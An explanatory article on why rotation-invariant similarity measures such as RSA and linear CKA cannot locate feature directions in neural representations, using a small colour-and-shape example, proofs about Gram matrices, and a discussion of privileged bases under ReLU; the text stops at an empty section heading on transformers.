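# Why rotation-invariant similarity measures such as RSA and CKA cannot identify feature directions

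## What do RSA and CKA compare, and what is a feature direction?

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centered kernel alignment (CKA) measure how alike the internal activity of two neural systems is. The systems may be two artificial neural networks, two layers of one network, two areas of a brain, or a network and a brain. The researcher presents the same inputs to both systems, works out which inputs produce similar activity within each system, and compares the two sets of similarities. The result is one number, which reaches 1 when the similarities among the inputs follow the same pattern in both systems. RSA comes from neuroscience and CKA from machine learning, but they are closely related, and in one common form they are the same calculation.

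RSA and CKA both compare relations between inputs. People who want to understand or edit a network usually also want to know which neuron, or combination of neurons, carries a particular property of the input, such as its colour. They cannot learn this from an RSA or CKA score. Linear CKA and RSA with Euclidean distances give exactly the same score after a rotation of either system's activity, and a rotation can move colour from one neuron into a mixture of many.

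### Activations, neurons and features

Suppose a researcher feeds n inputs to a layer of p neurons and records the responses in a representation matrix X, with one row per input and one column per neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of similarity measures, uses this layout for neural networks. It works equally well for brains, where a column might hold the firing rate of one cell or the signal from one voxel (the small block of tissue that is the unit of a brain scan).

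Each row of X is also a point in a space with p dimensions. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe a brain region in the same way, with each neuron supplying one dimension and its activity giving the coordinate along that dimension. This coordinate system is the neuron basis.

Each column of X is a tuning curve, which is one neuron's responses across the inputs. *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021) gives the classic example from Hubel and Wiesel, who showed edges to cats and found neurons in the visual cortex whose firing rate followed a bell-shaped curve around a preferred edge orientation. With n inputs, the curve is a list of n numbers.

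A small example uses four inputs: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. Network A has two neurons. One represents colour, with +1 for red and −1 for blue, and the other represents shape, with +1 for circle and −1 for square.

| Input | Neuron 1 (colour) | Neuron 2 (shape) |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | +1 | +1 |
| red square | +1 | −1 |
| blue circle | −1 | +1 |
| blue square | −1 | −1 |

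So X has four rows and two columns, and the four inputs are at the corners of a square with sides of length 2. Neuron 1's tuning curve is (1, 1, −1, −1), and neuron 2's is (1, −1, 1, −1).

Colour and shape are features of these inputs, meaning properties that the network's activations encode. To encode a feature, as we use the term here, is only to carry information about it. In *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026) call such a neural response *sensitive* to the feature, and they distinguish sensitivity from the causal claim that later stages of processing use the information. Network A is sensitive to colour even if no later stage uses neuron 1's activation.

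A feature direction is a vector w in activation space along which the activations vary with one feature. To read the feature, we project every input onto w by computing Xw, which gives one number per input. In Network A the colour direction is w = (1, 0), and Xw is (1, 1, −1, −1), positive for both red inputs and negative for both blue ones. The shape direction is (0, 1). The direction (1, 1) gives (2, 0, 0, −2), which separates the red circle from the blue square but gives the other two inputs the same value, so it does not cleanly read either feature.

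Kriegeskorte and Wei describe linear decoding as measuring how well a variable can be read off after the responses are projected onto some axis in response space. They point out that a tuning curve is also a projection, onto one neuron's axis. Each neuron therefore defines a direction, but nearly all directions in the space don't line up with any single neuron's axis. In Network A the feature directions happen to coincide with the neuron axes, but a network could also encode colour along a line between two axes, with some of the signal in both neurons.

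### Why not compare neurons one by one?

Two networks given the same inputs have no direct correspondence between their neurons, as Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021) explain in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*. The networks may differ in width, and even when the widths match, the order of the neurons is arbitrary. Comparing the tuning curve of neuron 1 in one network with that of neuron 1 in the other is therefore not a meaningful way to compare the networks.

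Comparing activations entry by entry can make two networks look very different when only the numbering of their neurons differs. Suppose we copy Network A and swap its two neurons, so that neuron 1 responds to shape and neuron 2 to colour. Subtracting one table from the other gives zeros in the rows for the red circle and the blue square, but differences of 2 and −2 in each of the other two rows. The overall distance (the square root of the summed squares) is therefore 4. Both networks are closer than that to a network whose activations are all zero, at a distance of √8, or about 2.8.

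The problem is worse for brains, because a researcher may want to relate single cells in a monkey to voxels in a person, or voxels to the units of a computer model. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) call this the correspondency problem in *Representational similarity analysis*, the paper that introduced RSA. Researchers can try to estimate a mapping between the two sets of channels, but Kriegeskorte and Kievit note that this is difficult and generally requires a separate set of experimental data.

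*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) describes two attempts by machine learning researchers to find the pairing. Li and colleagues (2015) searched for the one-to-one match between neurons that maximized their total correlation. Wang and colleagues (2018) looked for groups of neurons in two networks that could reproduce each other's activity through linear combinations, and found only very small groups in the intermediate layers.

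RSA and CKA avoid the search for matching neurons by comparing relations between inputs, which are already matched because both systems receive the same ones, such as the same red circle. For n inputs, each system yields an n × n table of these relations, however many neurons it has, and entry (i, j) describes the same two inputs in both tables.

### How RSA works

Kriegeskorte and Kievit divide RSA into three steps.

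1. Record the activity pattern for every input. This gives X for one system and Y for the other.
2. Within each system, compute the distance between the patterns for every pair of inputs, and put the distances in an n-by-n table. This is the dissimilarity matrix, usually abbreviated RDM.
3. Correlate the two dissimilarity matrices.

The second step requires choosing a distance. According to Pohl and colleagues, the most common is the correlation distance, which is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between two activity patterns across neurons. It subtracts each pattern's mean, so it ignores the overall level of activity. It is undefined for the red circle in Network A, because subtracting the mean from the pattern (1, 1) leaves only zeros. The Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance, and many researchers use its square. The Mahalanobis distance is a Euclidean distance that first rescales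 the space by the noise, so that a difference along a noisy direction counts for less. Kriegeskorte and Wei recommend it when noise is stronger in some directions than others, because it then tracks how well an observer could tell two stimuli apart, provided the noise is Gaussian and does not depend on the stimulus. A fourth option is the accuracy of a classifier trained to distinguish the two inputs.

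With squared Euclidean distances, the red circle (1, 1) and the red square (1, −1) in Network A lie 0² + 2² = 4 apart. The red circle and the blue square differ on both neurons and lie 2² + 2² = 8 apart. The full dissimilarity matrix is:

| | red circle | red square | blue circle | blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red circle** | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| **red square** | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| **blue circle** | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
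| **blue square** | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The diagonal is zero, since every input is at distance zero from itself, and the lower half repeats the upper half. So the third step uses only the n(n − 1)/2 entries above the diagonal. For Network A these are (4, 4, 8, 8, 4, 4), read row by row.

A score requires two systems to compare. Suppose the second is a network with a single neuron that responds to colour and ignores shape, with activations (1, 1, −1, −1). Inputs of the same colour are 0 apart and inputs of different colours are 4 apart, so the upper triangle is (0, 4, 4, 4, 4, 0). The Pearson correlation between the two systems' lists is 0.5. Kriegeskorte and Kievit mention that researchers often prefer Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the distances, when they cannot assume that the distances in the two systems are linearly related. Here it also gives 0.5. To judge whether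 a score is larger than chance would produce, researchers shuffle the input labels many times and recompute the score each time.

RSA is now a standard tool in neuroscience. *The topology of representational geometry* reports over 3,300 citations of the 2008 paper, and *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) provides software for the method. Pohl and colleagues think its most powerful application is perhaps comparison across systems, such as individuals, species, brain areas, or brains and artificial networks. A typical example is *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations for enhanced model-brain alignment*, which compares a vision model with human brain scans. Using 50 natural images, 40 artificial shapes and 10 letters as separate test sets, the researchers built a dissimilarity matrix for each layer of the model and each brain region,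 then computed the Spearman correlation between the layer and region matrices.

### How linear CKA works

CKA starts from the same two tables of activations as RSA but records similarities between inputs instead of distances. It first centers each column by subtracting that neuron's average response over the inputs. Both columns of Network A already average zero.

The second step is to take the dot product of the activation patterns for every pair of inputs. The table of these products is the Gram matrix, K = XXᵀ. In Network A the red circle has dot product 1·1 + 1·1 = 2 with itself, 1·1 + 1·(−1) = 0 with the red square, 1·(−1) + 1·1 = 0 with the blue circle, and 1·(−1) + 1·(−1) = −2 with the blue square. The other rows follow in the same way:

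| K | red circle | red square | blue circle | blue square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **red circle** | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| **red square** | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| **blue circle** | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| **blue square** | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Inputs that share one property have a dot product of 0, and inputs that share neither have −2.

Next comes a measure of agreement between K and the other system's Gram matrix, L = YYᵀ. CKA uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues had devised in 2005 as a test of whether two sets of variables are statistically independent:

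HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

Here tr is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), and H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ is the centering matrix, where I is the identity matrix and 1 is a column of n ones. Multiplying a Gram matrix by H on both sides makes every row and column sum to zero. If the columns of X and Y are already centered, this changes nothing, and the formula is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of K and L, divided by (n − 1)².

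HSIC grows when somebody multiplies all the activations of one network by a constant, so the last step divides that out:

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √( HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L) )

CKA is the cosine similarity between two centered Gram matrices, each treated as a long list of numbers. It ranges from 0 to 1. Linear CKA builds these matrices from dot products, but other kernels (functions that measure the similarity of two patterns) can replace the dot product. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a Gaussian (RBF) kernel, which gave similar results in most of their experiments, and they used the linear version by default.

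They also give an identity that connects this comparison of inputs to a comparison of neurons:

⟨vec(XXᵀ), vec(YYᵀ)⟩ = tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F

The left side is the entry-by-entry product of the two Gram matrices, added up ("vec" strings a matrix out into a list). The right side is the sum of the squared entries of YᵀX, and each of those entries is the dot product of one tuning curve from X with one from Y. The step from the middle to the right holds because a trace does not change when the last factor moves to the front: tr(XXᵀYYᵀ) = tr(YᵀXXᵀY), and the trace of a matrix times its own transpose is the sum of its squared entries. For centered activations these dot products are, up to the factor n − 1, the covariances between neurons. Linear CKA can then be written without any Gram matrix of inputs:

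CKA = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / ( ‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F )

The colour-only network can be used to check this. Its Gram matrix L has +1 for inputs of the same colour and −1 for inputs of different colours. Multiplying K and L entry by entry gives 8 from the diagonal and 8 from the four entries of −2, for a total of 16. The tuning curves give the same total, because the network's single tuning curve has dot product 4 with Network A's colour neuron and 0 with its shape neuron, and 4² + 0² = 16. The two norms in the denominator are √32 and 4, so CKA is 16/22.6, or about 0.71. The neurons don't need to be matched between networks, because the sum runs over every possible pair.

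Kornblith and colleagues argued in 2019 for using CKA to compare neural networks, but the formula is older. They took the name from earlier work on kernel methods, and they note that the linear version is equivalent to the RV coefficient, a statistic from 1976, and to a congruence coefficient from 1951. To test it, they trained ten convolutional networks (a standard design for images) with the same architecture from different random starting points. For each layer of one network, they tried to find the corresponding layer of another by picking the most similar one. This pick was correct 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 45.4% with linear regression, and between 1.4% and 15.1% with variants of canonical correlation analysis, an older method that looks for the best-correlated combinations of neurons in two networks. But on Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, all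 the measures passed the test.

Researchers have since used similarity measures like these to study many problems, including, according to Klabunde and colleagues, how representations change during training, how width and depth affect them, how supervised and unsupervised networks differ, and whether a small network trained to imitate a large one ends up with similar internal representations.

### How are the two related?

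On the same pair of networks RSA gave 0.5 and CKA 0.71, which makes them look like different measures. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, shows that most of the difference is bookkeeping. A squared Euclidean distance is a combination of dot products:

D_ij = K_ii + K_jj − 2K_ij

For the red circle and the blue square in Network A, this is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, as before. Centering the dissimilarity matrix D the way CKA centers a Gram matrix gives HDH. K_ii is constant along row i and K_jj is constant down column j, so centering removes both, and HDH = −2HKH. The factor of −2 appears in both systems and cancels in a cosine similarity. RSA with squared Euclidean distances, centered matrices and cosine similarity therefore equals linear CKA for any two systems. Williams states the same result for other kernels, provided the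 distances come from the kernel by the same formula.

The usual RSA recipe does not meet these conditions, and this changes the scores. The cosine similarity of the raw dissimilarity matrices for Network A and the colour-only network is 0.87. Centering the matrices first lowers it to 0.71, which is the CKA value. The Pearson correlation of the upper triangles is 0.5, because it leaves out the diagonal and subtracts one overall average instead of adjusting each row and column as the centering matrix does. The proof does not cover Spearman's correlation, which Williams sets aside as hard to analyse mathematically.

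Williams leaves open whether RSA users should center, but he gives a reason to consider it. With three inputs and two neurons, the uncentered cosine score is always at least 1/3, even when the two systems have a CKA of zero.

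## Why does rotating a representation leave the score unchanged, and what is lost?

Linear CKA depends on a network's activations only through the Gram matrix K = XXᵀ. RSA with Euclidean distances uses only the distances between activation vectors, and each squared distance is a combination of entries of K. So any change to the activations that preserves K also preserves both scores. Rotations are the only changes that preserve K when the number of neurons is fixed.

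### Rotating the activations does not change K

A rotation of a p-dimensional activation space is a p × p matrix Q with QQᵀ = QᵀQ = I. The definition covers reflections, and also permutations, which only renumber the neurons. To rotate a representation we multiply every row of X by Q, which gives the new table XQ. Its Gram matrix is

(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ

This still holds when we center X, because centering multiplies X from the left and the rotation multiplies it from the right, so the order of the two steps makes no difference. We can also apply different rotations to X and Y without changing K, L or the CKA between them.

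CKA is still rotation-invariant with a nonlinear kernel such as the Gaussian (RBF) kernel, which turns the distance d between two activation patterns into a similarity exp(−d²/2σ²). Rotations preserve d. They also preserve the width σ, because Kornblith and colleagues set it to a fraction of the median distance between inputs.

The effect is easy to see in Network A, in which neuron 1 responds to colour and neuron 2 to shape. Let Q have the rows (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. This turns the plane by 45 degrees and flips the sign of the second axis. The result is Network B:

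| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| red circle | √2 | 0 |
| red square | 0 | √2 |
| blue circle | 0 | −√2 |
| blue square | −√2 | 0 |

In Network B, the red circle has dot product 2 with itself, −2 with the blue square and 0 with the other two inputs, as in Network A. The other rows of the Gram matrix also match, so the CKA between the two networks is 1. The formula based on tuning curves also gives 1. Each of the four dot products between a tuning curve of A and one of B is 2√2 or −2√2, so their squares add up to 32, and the denominator is √32 · √32 = 32.

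Yet every tuning curve is different. Neuron 1 of Network B responds positively to the red circle, negatively to the blue square and not at all to the other two inputs. It has a correlation of 0.71 with both colour and shape. Neuron 2 has a correlation of 0.71 with colour and −0.71 with shape. Network B still represents both features, but it has no neuron for colour alone or shape alone. The colour direction has moved from (1, 0) to (1, 1)/√2, and the shape direction from (0, 1) to (1, −1)/√2. In general, if w reads a feature from X, then Qᵀw reads the same feature from XQ, because XQQᵀw = Xw.

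The difference matters when editing a network. Silencing neuron 1 in Network A removes colour and leaves shape intact. In Network B, the same edit makes the red circle and the blue square indistinguishable, while the red square and the blue circle remain distinct.

Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most, cannot identify the colour and shape directions here. XᵀX is 4 times the identity matrix in both networks, so the variance is the same along every direction in the plane, and any pair of perpendicular directions is an equally valid result. If colour varied more than shape, the first principal component would be the colour direction in both networks. But a researcher would need the activations X to compute it, and it would match colour only because that feature happened to lie along the direction of greatest variance.

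### Only rotations preserve K

Now suppose two representations have equal Gram matrices, XXᵀ = YYᵀ. If one network is narrower, we add columns of zeros to its table until the widths match, as Williams and colleagues suggest for comparing networks of unequal size. These columns act as neurons that always output zero, so they do not change any dot product. A rotation Q with Y = XQ then always exists, and we can build it using the singular value decomposition.

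1. Write X = UΣVᵀ. Here U and V have orthonormal columns (of length 1 and perpendicular to one another), and Σ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, one for each dimension that the activations occupy. It follows that XXᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ, and therefore YYᵀ = UΣ²Uᵀ as well.
2. Define W = YᵀUΣ⁻¹. Its columns are also orthonormal, because WᵀW = Σ⁻¹Uᵀ(YYᵀ)UΣ⁻¹ = Σ⁻¹Σ²Σ⁻¹ = I.
3. Then UΣWᵀ = UUᵀY. Multiplying by UUᵀ projects onto the space spanned by the columns of U. The columns of Y already lie in that space, since it is also the space spanned by the columns of YYᵀ. So the projection changes nothing, and Y = UΣWᵀ.
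4. The two representations now differ only in that X has V where Y has W. Add further columns V⊥ and W⊥ to complete V and W to full orthonormal bases of the activation space, and set Q = VWᵀ + V⊥W⊥ᵀ. This matrix carries one orthonormal basis onto another, so it is a rotation, and XQ = UΣVᵀVWᵀ = UΣWᵀ = Y.

A second route goes through the Procrustes distance, which is what remains of the difference between two representations after the best rotation of one onto the other:

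min over Q of ‖XQ − Y‖_F = √( ‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖XᵀY‖_* )

The last term is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. Klabunde and colleagues note that the Procrustes distance equals the Bures distance between the two Gram matrices. The Bures distance is a metric on such matrices, so it is zero only when the two are equal. The Procrustes distance is zero only when a rotation maps X onto Y, so the Gram matrices are equal exactly when such a rotation exists.

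For Networks A and B, both squared norms are 8 and the singular values of XᵀY are 4 and 4, so the Procrustes distance is √(8 + 8 − 16) = 0. Williams and colleagues also define a version that only allows the neurons to be renumbered. This distance is about 2.16 here, because no renumbering turns a colour neuron and a shape neuron into two mixed neurons.

### What does a score of 1 mean?

CKA is the cosine similarity between two centered Gram matrices, K and L, so it equals 1 only when L = cK for some c > 0. For linear CKA on centered activations X and Y, this means YYᵀ = (√c X)(√c X)ᵀ, and by the result just proved, Y = √c XQ for some rotation Q. A linear CKA of 1 therefore means the centered representations are the same up to rotation and overall scale.

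A perfect RSA score guarantees less than a perfect CKA score. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), RSA with Spearman's correlation gives a perfect score whenever both representations rank the pairs of inputs by similarity in the same order. Suppose one single-neuron network maps three inputs to 0, 1 and 3, and another maps them to 0, 1 and 10. In both, the first two inputs are closest and the first and third are farthest apart, so the Spearman score is 1. But no combination of rotation and rescaling turns one set of activations into the other, so their CKA is 0.94 rather than 1.

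*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) orders rotation-invariant quantities by how much of the geometry they retain. The Gram matrix determines the distances, which determine the order of pairs from closest to farthest. That order determines how the other inputs rank by distance from any given input, and the ranking determines the input's nearest neighbours. Linear CKA depends on the distances up to a common factor, and a Pearson correlation between distance matrices depends on them up to a common factor and an added constant. The paper uses this ordering to explain why four studies of whether large models converge on a shared representation reached conflicting conclusions, since their measures retain different amounts of the geometry. The choice among these measures makes no difference for feature directions, because all of them can be computed from the Gram matrix and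 so don't change under rotation.

### What K retains and the single number does not

Activations are turned into a score in two steps, and each discards different information. The first step, from X to K, discards only the orientation of the cloud of points relative to the neuron axes. By the converse proof, K is enough to reconstruct the cloud up to that orientation, with every distance and angle intact.

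That is enough to determine which features a linear decoder can read. Take ridge regression, which fits a weight vector w to a feature y while penalizing long vectors, with a constant λ setting the strength of the penalty. For centered data its weights and its predictions are

w = Xᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y  and  Xw = K(K + λI)⁻¹y

The predictions depend on the representation only through K, while the weights also depend on X itself. With λ = 1 and colour as the feature, the predictions are 0.8 for red and −0.8 for blue in both networks, but the weights are (0.8, 0) in Network A and about (0.57, 0.57) in Network B. So K determines how well colour can be read but not the direction along which to read it.

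K also determines which features a linear decoder cannot recover. For example, suppose a feature is +1 for the red circle and the blue square and −1 for the other two inputs. Multiplying K by this pattern gives zero, so no linear decoder can recover any of it from either network.

This reasoning treats the recorded activations as exact. If they are noisy, it needs the assumption that the noise is equally strong in every direction and for every input. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) states that, under this assumption, each distance in a distance matrix determines how well an observer could discriminate the two patterns, and the whole matrix determines the encoded information. If neuron 2 is instead so noisy that it is useless, the noise-free Gram matrices of Networks A and B are still identical, but the networks differ in which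 features can be read. Network A loses shape, while colour remains perfectly readable. In Network B, neither feature is fully readable, because the remaining neuron separates the red circle from the blue square but gives the same response to a red square and a blue circle.

Reducing K to one number discards which features the two systems share. A network with a single shape neuron gets the same scores against Network A as the colour-only network did, 0.71 for CKA and 0.5 for RSA, even though the shape and colour networks have a CKA of 0 with each other. We cannot tell from a CKA of 0.71 alone whether a network shares colour or shape with Network A.

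The Gram matrices themselves can show which patterns over the inputs two networks agree on. Kornblith and colleagues propose applying one network's Gram matrix to the eigenvectors of the other's, each of which is a pattern over the inputs. The networks agree on a pattern if the matrix only rescales it, and disagree if the matrix changes its direction or sends it to zero. For example, the colour network's Gram matrix multiplies the colour pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) by 4 and sends the shape pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) to zero.

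Kornblith and colleagues applied this to two networks trained from different random starting points on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The networks shared the patterns with large eigenvalues, which occupied far fewer dimensions than the activations. In the layer just before the output, the shared part had about 10 dimensions, the same as the number of classes. The method still yields patterns over inputs, not directions in activation space. In Network A it does not even separate the colour and shape patterns, because they have the same eigenvalue and any mixture of the two is also an eigenvector.

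### Why would anyone want a measure that rotations cannot change?

Kornblith and colleagues chose rotation invariance for two reasons. First, a useful measure must not change when someone renumbers the neurons, and invariance to rotations includes that. Invariance to permutations alone would also meet this need, so the second reason comes from how networks learn. Before training, a layer's weights are random, often drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution, and such a distribution has no preferred direction. Rotating the activations that enter the layer by a fixed Q therefore leaves the distribution of training trajectories unchanged. For these weights, the neuron axes are no more natural than any other axes, although the nonlinearity that each neuron applies to its own activation can break this symmetry.

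Some representations have axes that are meaningful from the start. Klabunde and colleagues give the example of interpretable word embeddings, in which an axis may run from "dark" to "bright". They argue that it makes no sense to treat rotated versions of such a representation as equivalent.

Raghu and colleagues had argued in 2017 for a much wider invariance, to every invertible linear map, including those that stretch some directions more than others. Suppose the next layer computes σ(XW + β), with weights W, biases β and nonlinearity σ. If we replace X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, for an invertible matrix A, their product is still XW, so the output is the same. The network appears to work as before, so perhaps a similarity score should not change either.

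Kornblith and colleagues object first that such a measure becomes useless when there are at least as many neurons as inputs. This is their Theorem 1. Let X and Y be any two n × p representations of rank n, meaning that the activation patterns of the n inputs are linearly independent. Add p − n rows to X, chosen perpendicular to its existing rows, to make an invertible p × p matrix X′. Do the same for Y to make Y′. Then A = X′⁻¹Y′ is invertible, and XA = Y. A measure s that is invariant to invertible linear maps must therefore satisfy

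s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z)

for every third representation Z. All representations of full rank receive the same score, however little they have in common. Centering removes one dimension, so for centered activations the problem begins at n − 1 neurons. The case is common in practice. Some convolutional networks have layers with more neurons than there are examples in the whole training set, and it would be odd if measuring similarity took more examples than training did.

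Their other objection is that stretching a representation does change how a network learns. Gradient descent moves fastest along high-variance directions, so if training stops early, the solution depends on how the inputs are scaled. Scale also carries information that is consistent across networks. Networks trained from different random starting points have similar large principal components, and in the Transformers that Kornblith and colleagues tested, attention and feed-forward sublayers differed in the scale of their features. CKA showed this difference at one point in the sublayer where canonical correlation analysis (CCA) could not, because rescaling individual neurons doesn't change the CCA result.

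A measure that is invariant to rotations and to rescaling each neuron separately is also invariant to every invertible linear map. This follows from the singular value decomposition, which expresses any such map as a rotation, then a separate rescaling of each axis, then another rotation. Kornblith and colleagues instead choose invariance to rotations and to a single scale factor for the whole representation.

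The table shows which transformations leave the scores of common measures unchanged (marked "Yes"). Most entries come from the comparisons by Kornblith and colleagues and by Klabunde and colleagues.

| Measure | Renumbering neurons | Rotation | One scale factor for all activations | Any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | yes | no |
| RBF CKA, with σ tied to the median distance | yes | yes | yes | no |
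| RSA with Euclidean distance | yes | yes | yes | no |
| RSA with cosine distance | yes | yes | yes | no |
| RSA with correlation distance | yes | no | yes | no |
| Procrustes distance | yes | yes | no | no |
| Linear regression (R²) | yes | yes | yes | only for the network used as predictor |
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA (CCA after dropping low-variance components) | yes | yes | yes | only if it keeps the same subspace |
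| Soft-matching distance (pairs individual neurons) | yes | no | yes | no |

### The exception: RSA with correlation distance

Correlation distance is not exactly invariant to rotation. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* (2024) describes it as cosine distance computed after subtracting each pattern's own mean.

Rotation can change the correlation distance between two patterns even though it preserves their Euclidean distance. For example, suppose two inputs produce the patterns (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) across three neurons. Subtracting each pattern's mean of 1/3 gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3), whose correlation is −0.5. A 45° rotation in the plane of the first two neurons turns the original patterns into (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (−1, 1, 0)/√2. The second pattern now has a mean of zero, and the correlation is 0. The correlation distance has dropped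 from 1.5 to 1, while the Euclidean distance is still √2.

A rotation can change RSA scores based on correlation, but only because correlation subtracts each pattern's mean. It does not change the cosine between patterns i and j, which is K_ij / √(K_ii K_jj) and is 0 both before and after the rotation in the example. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) is therefore too broad in attributing RSA's sensitivity to rotations to its use of correlation or cosine similarity in place of dot products.

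A short calculation shows what the subtraction does. Removing each pattern's mean is the same as removing the component of the pattern along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), in which all neurons change together. If we rotate first and subtract afterwards, the Gram matrix is

X(I − qqᵀ)Xᵀ, where q = Q(1, 1, …, 1)ᵀ/√p

Rotating the activations has the same effect as leaving them unrotated and removing a different direction q. The effect on the score depends on how much of each pattern lies along the removed direction. It may be very small for activations that average near zero across many neurons, but larger for firing rates, which are never negative, because the overall level of activity can make up a large part of the pattern.

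This sensitivity still does not reveal a feature direction. The formula singles out only the direction in which all neurons change together, and it does so whatever the network has learned. The many rotations that keep this direction fixed all preserve the score. For instance, a half turn about (1, 1, 1) takes (1, 0, 0) to (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (0, 1, 0) to (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). Each vector's activity was in one neuron and is now spread over three, but the correlation between the two vectors is still −0.5.

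In this version of RSA, a translation, which adds the same vector to every input's pattern, generally changes the correlations. The exception is a vector with the same value for every neuron, because the subtraction removes it. *Topological Representational Similarity Analysis in Brains and Beyond* is therefore correct in general when it states that shifts of the origin affect the correlation distance, although Klabunde and colleagues list this version of RSA as invariant to translations.

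### Identical representations can still learn differently

Even a perfect match between representations leaves open how two networks would change under further training. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proves this for the head of a network, the final linear layer that turns activations into outputs. For one training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's weights is the product of two vectors: the activation a that enters the head, and the error e at the outputs, roughly the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. The Fisher matrix averages the products of such gradients over a task's examples, so it describes the directions in which training would move the weights. Sweeney compares two tasks by the cosine similarity between their Fisher matrices, which he calls Fisher alignment. Its numerator is the average of

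(a · a′)² (e · e′)²

over pairs of examples, with one example from each task. CKA and RSA depend on the activations and not on the errors.

Suppose we attach a head with four outputs, "red", "blue", "circle" and "square", to Network A. One task is to name the colour and the other is to name the shape, and each task computes probabilities only over its own two labels. Both tasks use the same activations, so CKA is 1. But the colour task has errors only at the first two outputs and the shape task only at the last two, so every product e · e′ between their error vectors is zero. The Fisher alignment between the tasks is therefore also zero, while each task's alignment with itself is 1. Sweeney's Theorem 3.2 uses this construction to show that for any measure computed from representations alone, there are two tasks with identical representations and a Fisher alignment of zero, so no formula can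 convert a CKA score into a Fisher alignment. Sweeney extends the result to RSA and SVCCA.

The two representations are equal neuron by neuron, so a measure that matched individual neurons would also give a perfect score, and rotation is therefore not the cause here. Comparing activations cannot supply the missing information about the labels. The proof also applies only to the head and requires both tasks to share one set of outputs.

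Sweeney tested the idea on Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. Every prompt for a given dataset ended with "The answer is", and only the pair of answer words varied, such as Yes/No or True/False. The model's activations at that point depend only on the text so far, so they were identical for all pairs. Yet fine-tuning on one pair helped some of the other pairs much more than others. A method that used only activations picked the best pair for fine-tuning 20% of the time, which is chance level. Sweeney's estimate of Fisher alignment picked it 66.7% of the time, and a score based on the errors alone picked it 72.2% of the time. On 100 ordinary text domains, where the activations do differ, the activation method and Fisher alignment performed about equally well, at 46.3% and 45.7%.

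## Does it matter which neurons carry a feature?

Networks A and B hold the same information about colour and shape, but researchers disagree about whether the difference between their neurons matters. Some think it doesn't, because the next layer's weights can undo any rotation, or any other invertible linear map. On this view, the neuron basis is an accident of training and only the geometry matters. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, call this the arbitrary basis hypothesis. It predicts that two networks trained on the same task may learn the same geometry with randomly rotated axes.

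Khosla and Williams defend the opposite position, which they call the convergent basis hypothesis. It predicts that separately trained networks develop similar tuning curves as well as similar geometry. They argue that the case for arbitrary axes ignores the nonlinearity, the function a layer applies to each neuron's activation separately. The next layer's weights can undo a rotation applied after the nonlinearity, but may not be able to undo one applied before it.

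### What a ReLU does to Networks A and B

The most familiar nonlinearity is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative activations with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Suppose Networks A and B both pass their activations through a ReLU:

| Input | Network A before | Network A after | Network B before | Network B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (√2, 0) | (√2, 0) |
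| red square | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | (0, √2) | (0, √2) |
| blue circle | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, −√2) | (0, 0) |
| blue square | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (−√2, 0) | (0, 0) |

Network A still separates all four inputs. Network B now gives both blue inputs the same activations, (0, 0), so no later layer can distinguish a blue circle from a blue square. Network B still encodes colour, because its two activations sum to √2 for red inputs and 0 for blue ones, but it encodes shape only for red inputs.

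Before the ReLU, the CKA between the two networks was 1. After it, the squared dot products between their centered tuning curves add up to 2, and the two norms in the denominator are √2 and √5, so the CKA is 2/√10, or about 0.63. Applying the same standard operation to both networks made two representations with a perfect score clearly different.

The loss depends on where the ReLU cuts off. If each neuron in Network B had a bias of √2, no activation would be negative and the ReLU would change nothing. The example shows that a rotation before a ReLU can change what the network computes, but it doesn't prove that mixed neurons always lose information, because a trained network can adjust its biases and weights.

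Renumbering the neurons or multiplying their activations by positive constants gives the same result whether done before or after a ReLU, but a 45-degree rotation does not. The neuron axes therefore have a role in the computation that other directions lack, which makes the neuron basis a privileged basis. Features tend to line up with single neurons in such a basis, although how strongly they do so has to be measured experimentally.

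### Which parts of a transformer have a privileged basis?

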